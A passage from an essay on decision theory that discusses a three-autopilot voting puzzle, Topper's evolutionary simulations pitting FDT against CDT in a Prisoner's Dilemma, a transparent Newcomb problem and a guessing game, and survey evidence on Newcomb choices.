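One case in the same comments needs no predictor and treats everybody alike. An aircraft has three identical, working autopilots, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them give. An autopilot that follows CDT calculates that the other two will agree with each other and so decide the outcome whatever it does. Every command it could give therefore has the same value, and it has no reason to steer the plane correctly. Schwarz finds a version with three human pilots perplexing for CDT, though he suggests that the designer of such a system should treat the whole system as the agent.

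The commenter expects FDT to do even worse, because a follower of FDT who supposes that the autopilots would always have given a different command in circumstances like these has to imagine a different past, which wouldn't fit what the instruments now show. She can reply that she is setting the output for the present readings, and that earlier readings were different inputs and so belong to different computations. The worry remains for any earlier moments when the readings were exactly the same. Schwarz says he would like to see a simple example that confirms it.

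### An evolutionary simulation

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation in which agents of different types played games for points. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced, 1% died, and another 0.1% mutated into a random type. Higher scorers were more likely to reproduce, and lower scorers were more likely to die.

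The first game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 points each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. Ten thousand agents started out as equal numbers of Cooperators, Defectors and followers of FDT. The Defectors stood in for CDT. Before playing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. Only the followers of FDT used it, cooperating when it identified the opponent as one of their own and defecting otherwise. Breaking down Topper's calculation for the first generation gives these average scores:

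| Opponent | FDT scores | Defector scores | Cooperator scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3.85 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperator | 9.85 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| Follower of FDT | 6.70 | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Average | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

FDT spread until it dominated the population, but its followers did slightly worse than the Defectors against each of the other two types, because they sometimes cooperated by mistake. Their whole advantage came from recognising each other. Any group whose members could recognise and cooperate with one another would have done just as well, even without knowing any decision theory. FDT adds a way to work out when such cooperation is worthwhile.

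By the same calculation, cooperating with an agent that appears to be a fellow follower is worthwhile at the start only if the signal is right more than about 71% of the time. If the Cooperators die out and the other two types are equally common, the threshold falls to about 64%. This fits Topper's results, in which FDT had no advantage at 60% but eventually won at around 65%.

This game isn't fair by Yudkowsky's standard, because the payoffs depend on how an agent decides as well as on what it does. A follower of FDT cooperates with another follower 90% of the time but with a Cooperator only 5% of the time, although the Cooperator never defects.

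Topper also tried starting with many more followers of CDT, and the followers of FDT still took over. He concludes that FDT can invade a CDT population. But without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine followers of CDT to one of FDT. While followers of FDT are rare, they defect like everybody else and score the same. Random mutation pushes any mixture towards equal numbers regardless of scores, and the followers of FDT began to cooperate only when the two groups were about equal. Their growth up to that point was therefore mainly due to mutation.

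In the second game, agents faced the transparent boxes one at a time, with 1,000 points in one box, a possible 10,000 in the other, and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT's followers average 9,910 points and CDT's average 1,100, so FDT took over very quickly, even in a population that began with no followers of FDT at all. When the small prize is *L*, the large one *H* and the accuracy *p*, leaving the small prize behind pays if

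$$(2p-1)H > pL$$

Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random in six runs, and FDT quickly dominated three of them. Causal decision theorists would have predicted this, since they already agree that one-boxers get richer. Procedures reproduced according to their average score, which is the measure in dispute.

In the third game, every agent tried to guess two-thirds of the average of all guesses, which could range from 0 to 100. A third of the agents guessed at random, and the rest followed CDT or FDT. In the first round, FDT's followers guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and CDT's guessed 23.68. The scoring greatly magnified this difference, because an agent earned 1 divided by its error, up to a maximum of 1,000 points. FDT's followers therefore earned 1,000 points, while CDT's earned 0.38 for an error of 2.63. FDT settled at about 78% of the population and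 CDT at 22%.

The CDT agents lost because Topper programmed them to leave each other out when estimating the average, which he acknowledges is a shallow model. CDT lets an agent use everything she knows about the other players, including that they reason as she does. In a population of thousands, one guess has almost no effect on the average, so a CDT agent who predicted the others correctly would guess nearly the same number as an FDT agent.

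### What people choose

In the PhilPapers survey, more respondents chose two boxes than one in Newcomb's problem, but neither choice had a majority, even among professional philosophers.

Topper reports that 19,196 people entered a Danish newspaper's version of the guessing game, which had a prize of about 5,000 kroner, and that the winning guess was 21.6. Random guesses would average 50, two-thirds of that is 33.3, and two-thirds of that is 22.2, so the winner had reasoned about two steps ahead. Topper thinks that people who play this way, expecting others to think as they do, resemble followers of FDT more than followers of CDT. But the average guess must have been about 32.4, so most people can't have followed the reasoning all the way to zero. The result fits both theories, because a follower of CDT who expected the others to stop after one step would also have guessed about 21.6.

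Survey answers about Newcomb's problem are just as hard to interpret. A respondent who takes one box may reject CDT, or she may accept it and think there is a small chance that her choice causes the box to be full. A respondent who takes both may be a convinced causal decision theorist, or she may not believe that anyone could predict her. Respondents also don't stand to win a real million. Even if they all understood the problem and answered sincerely, their answers would show what people choose, not what it is rational to choose. The same goes for answers from AI language models, which learn from text by people on both sides.
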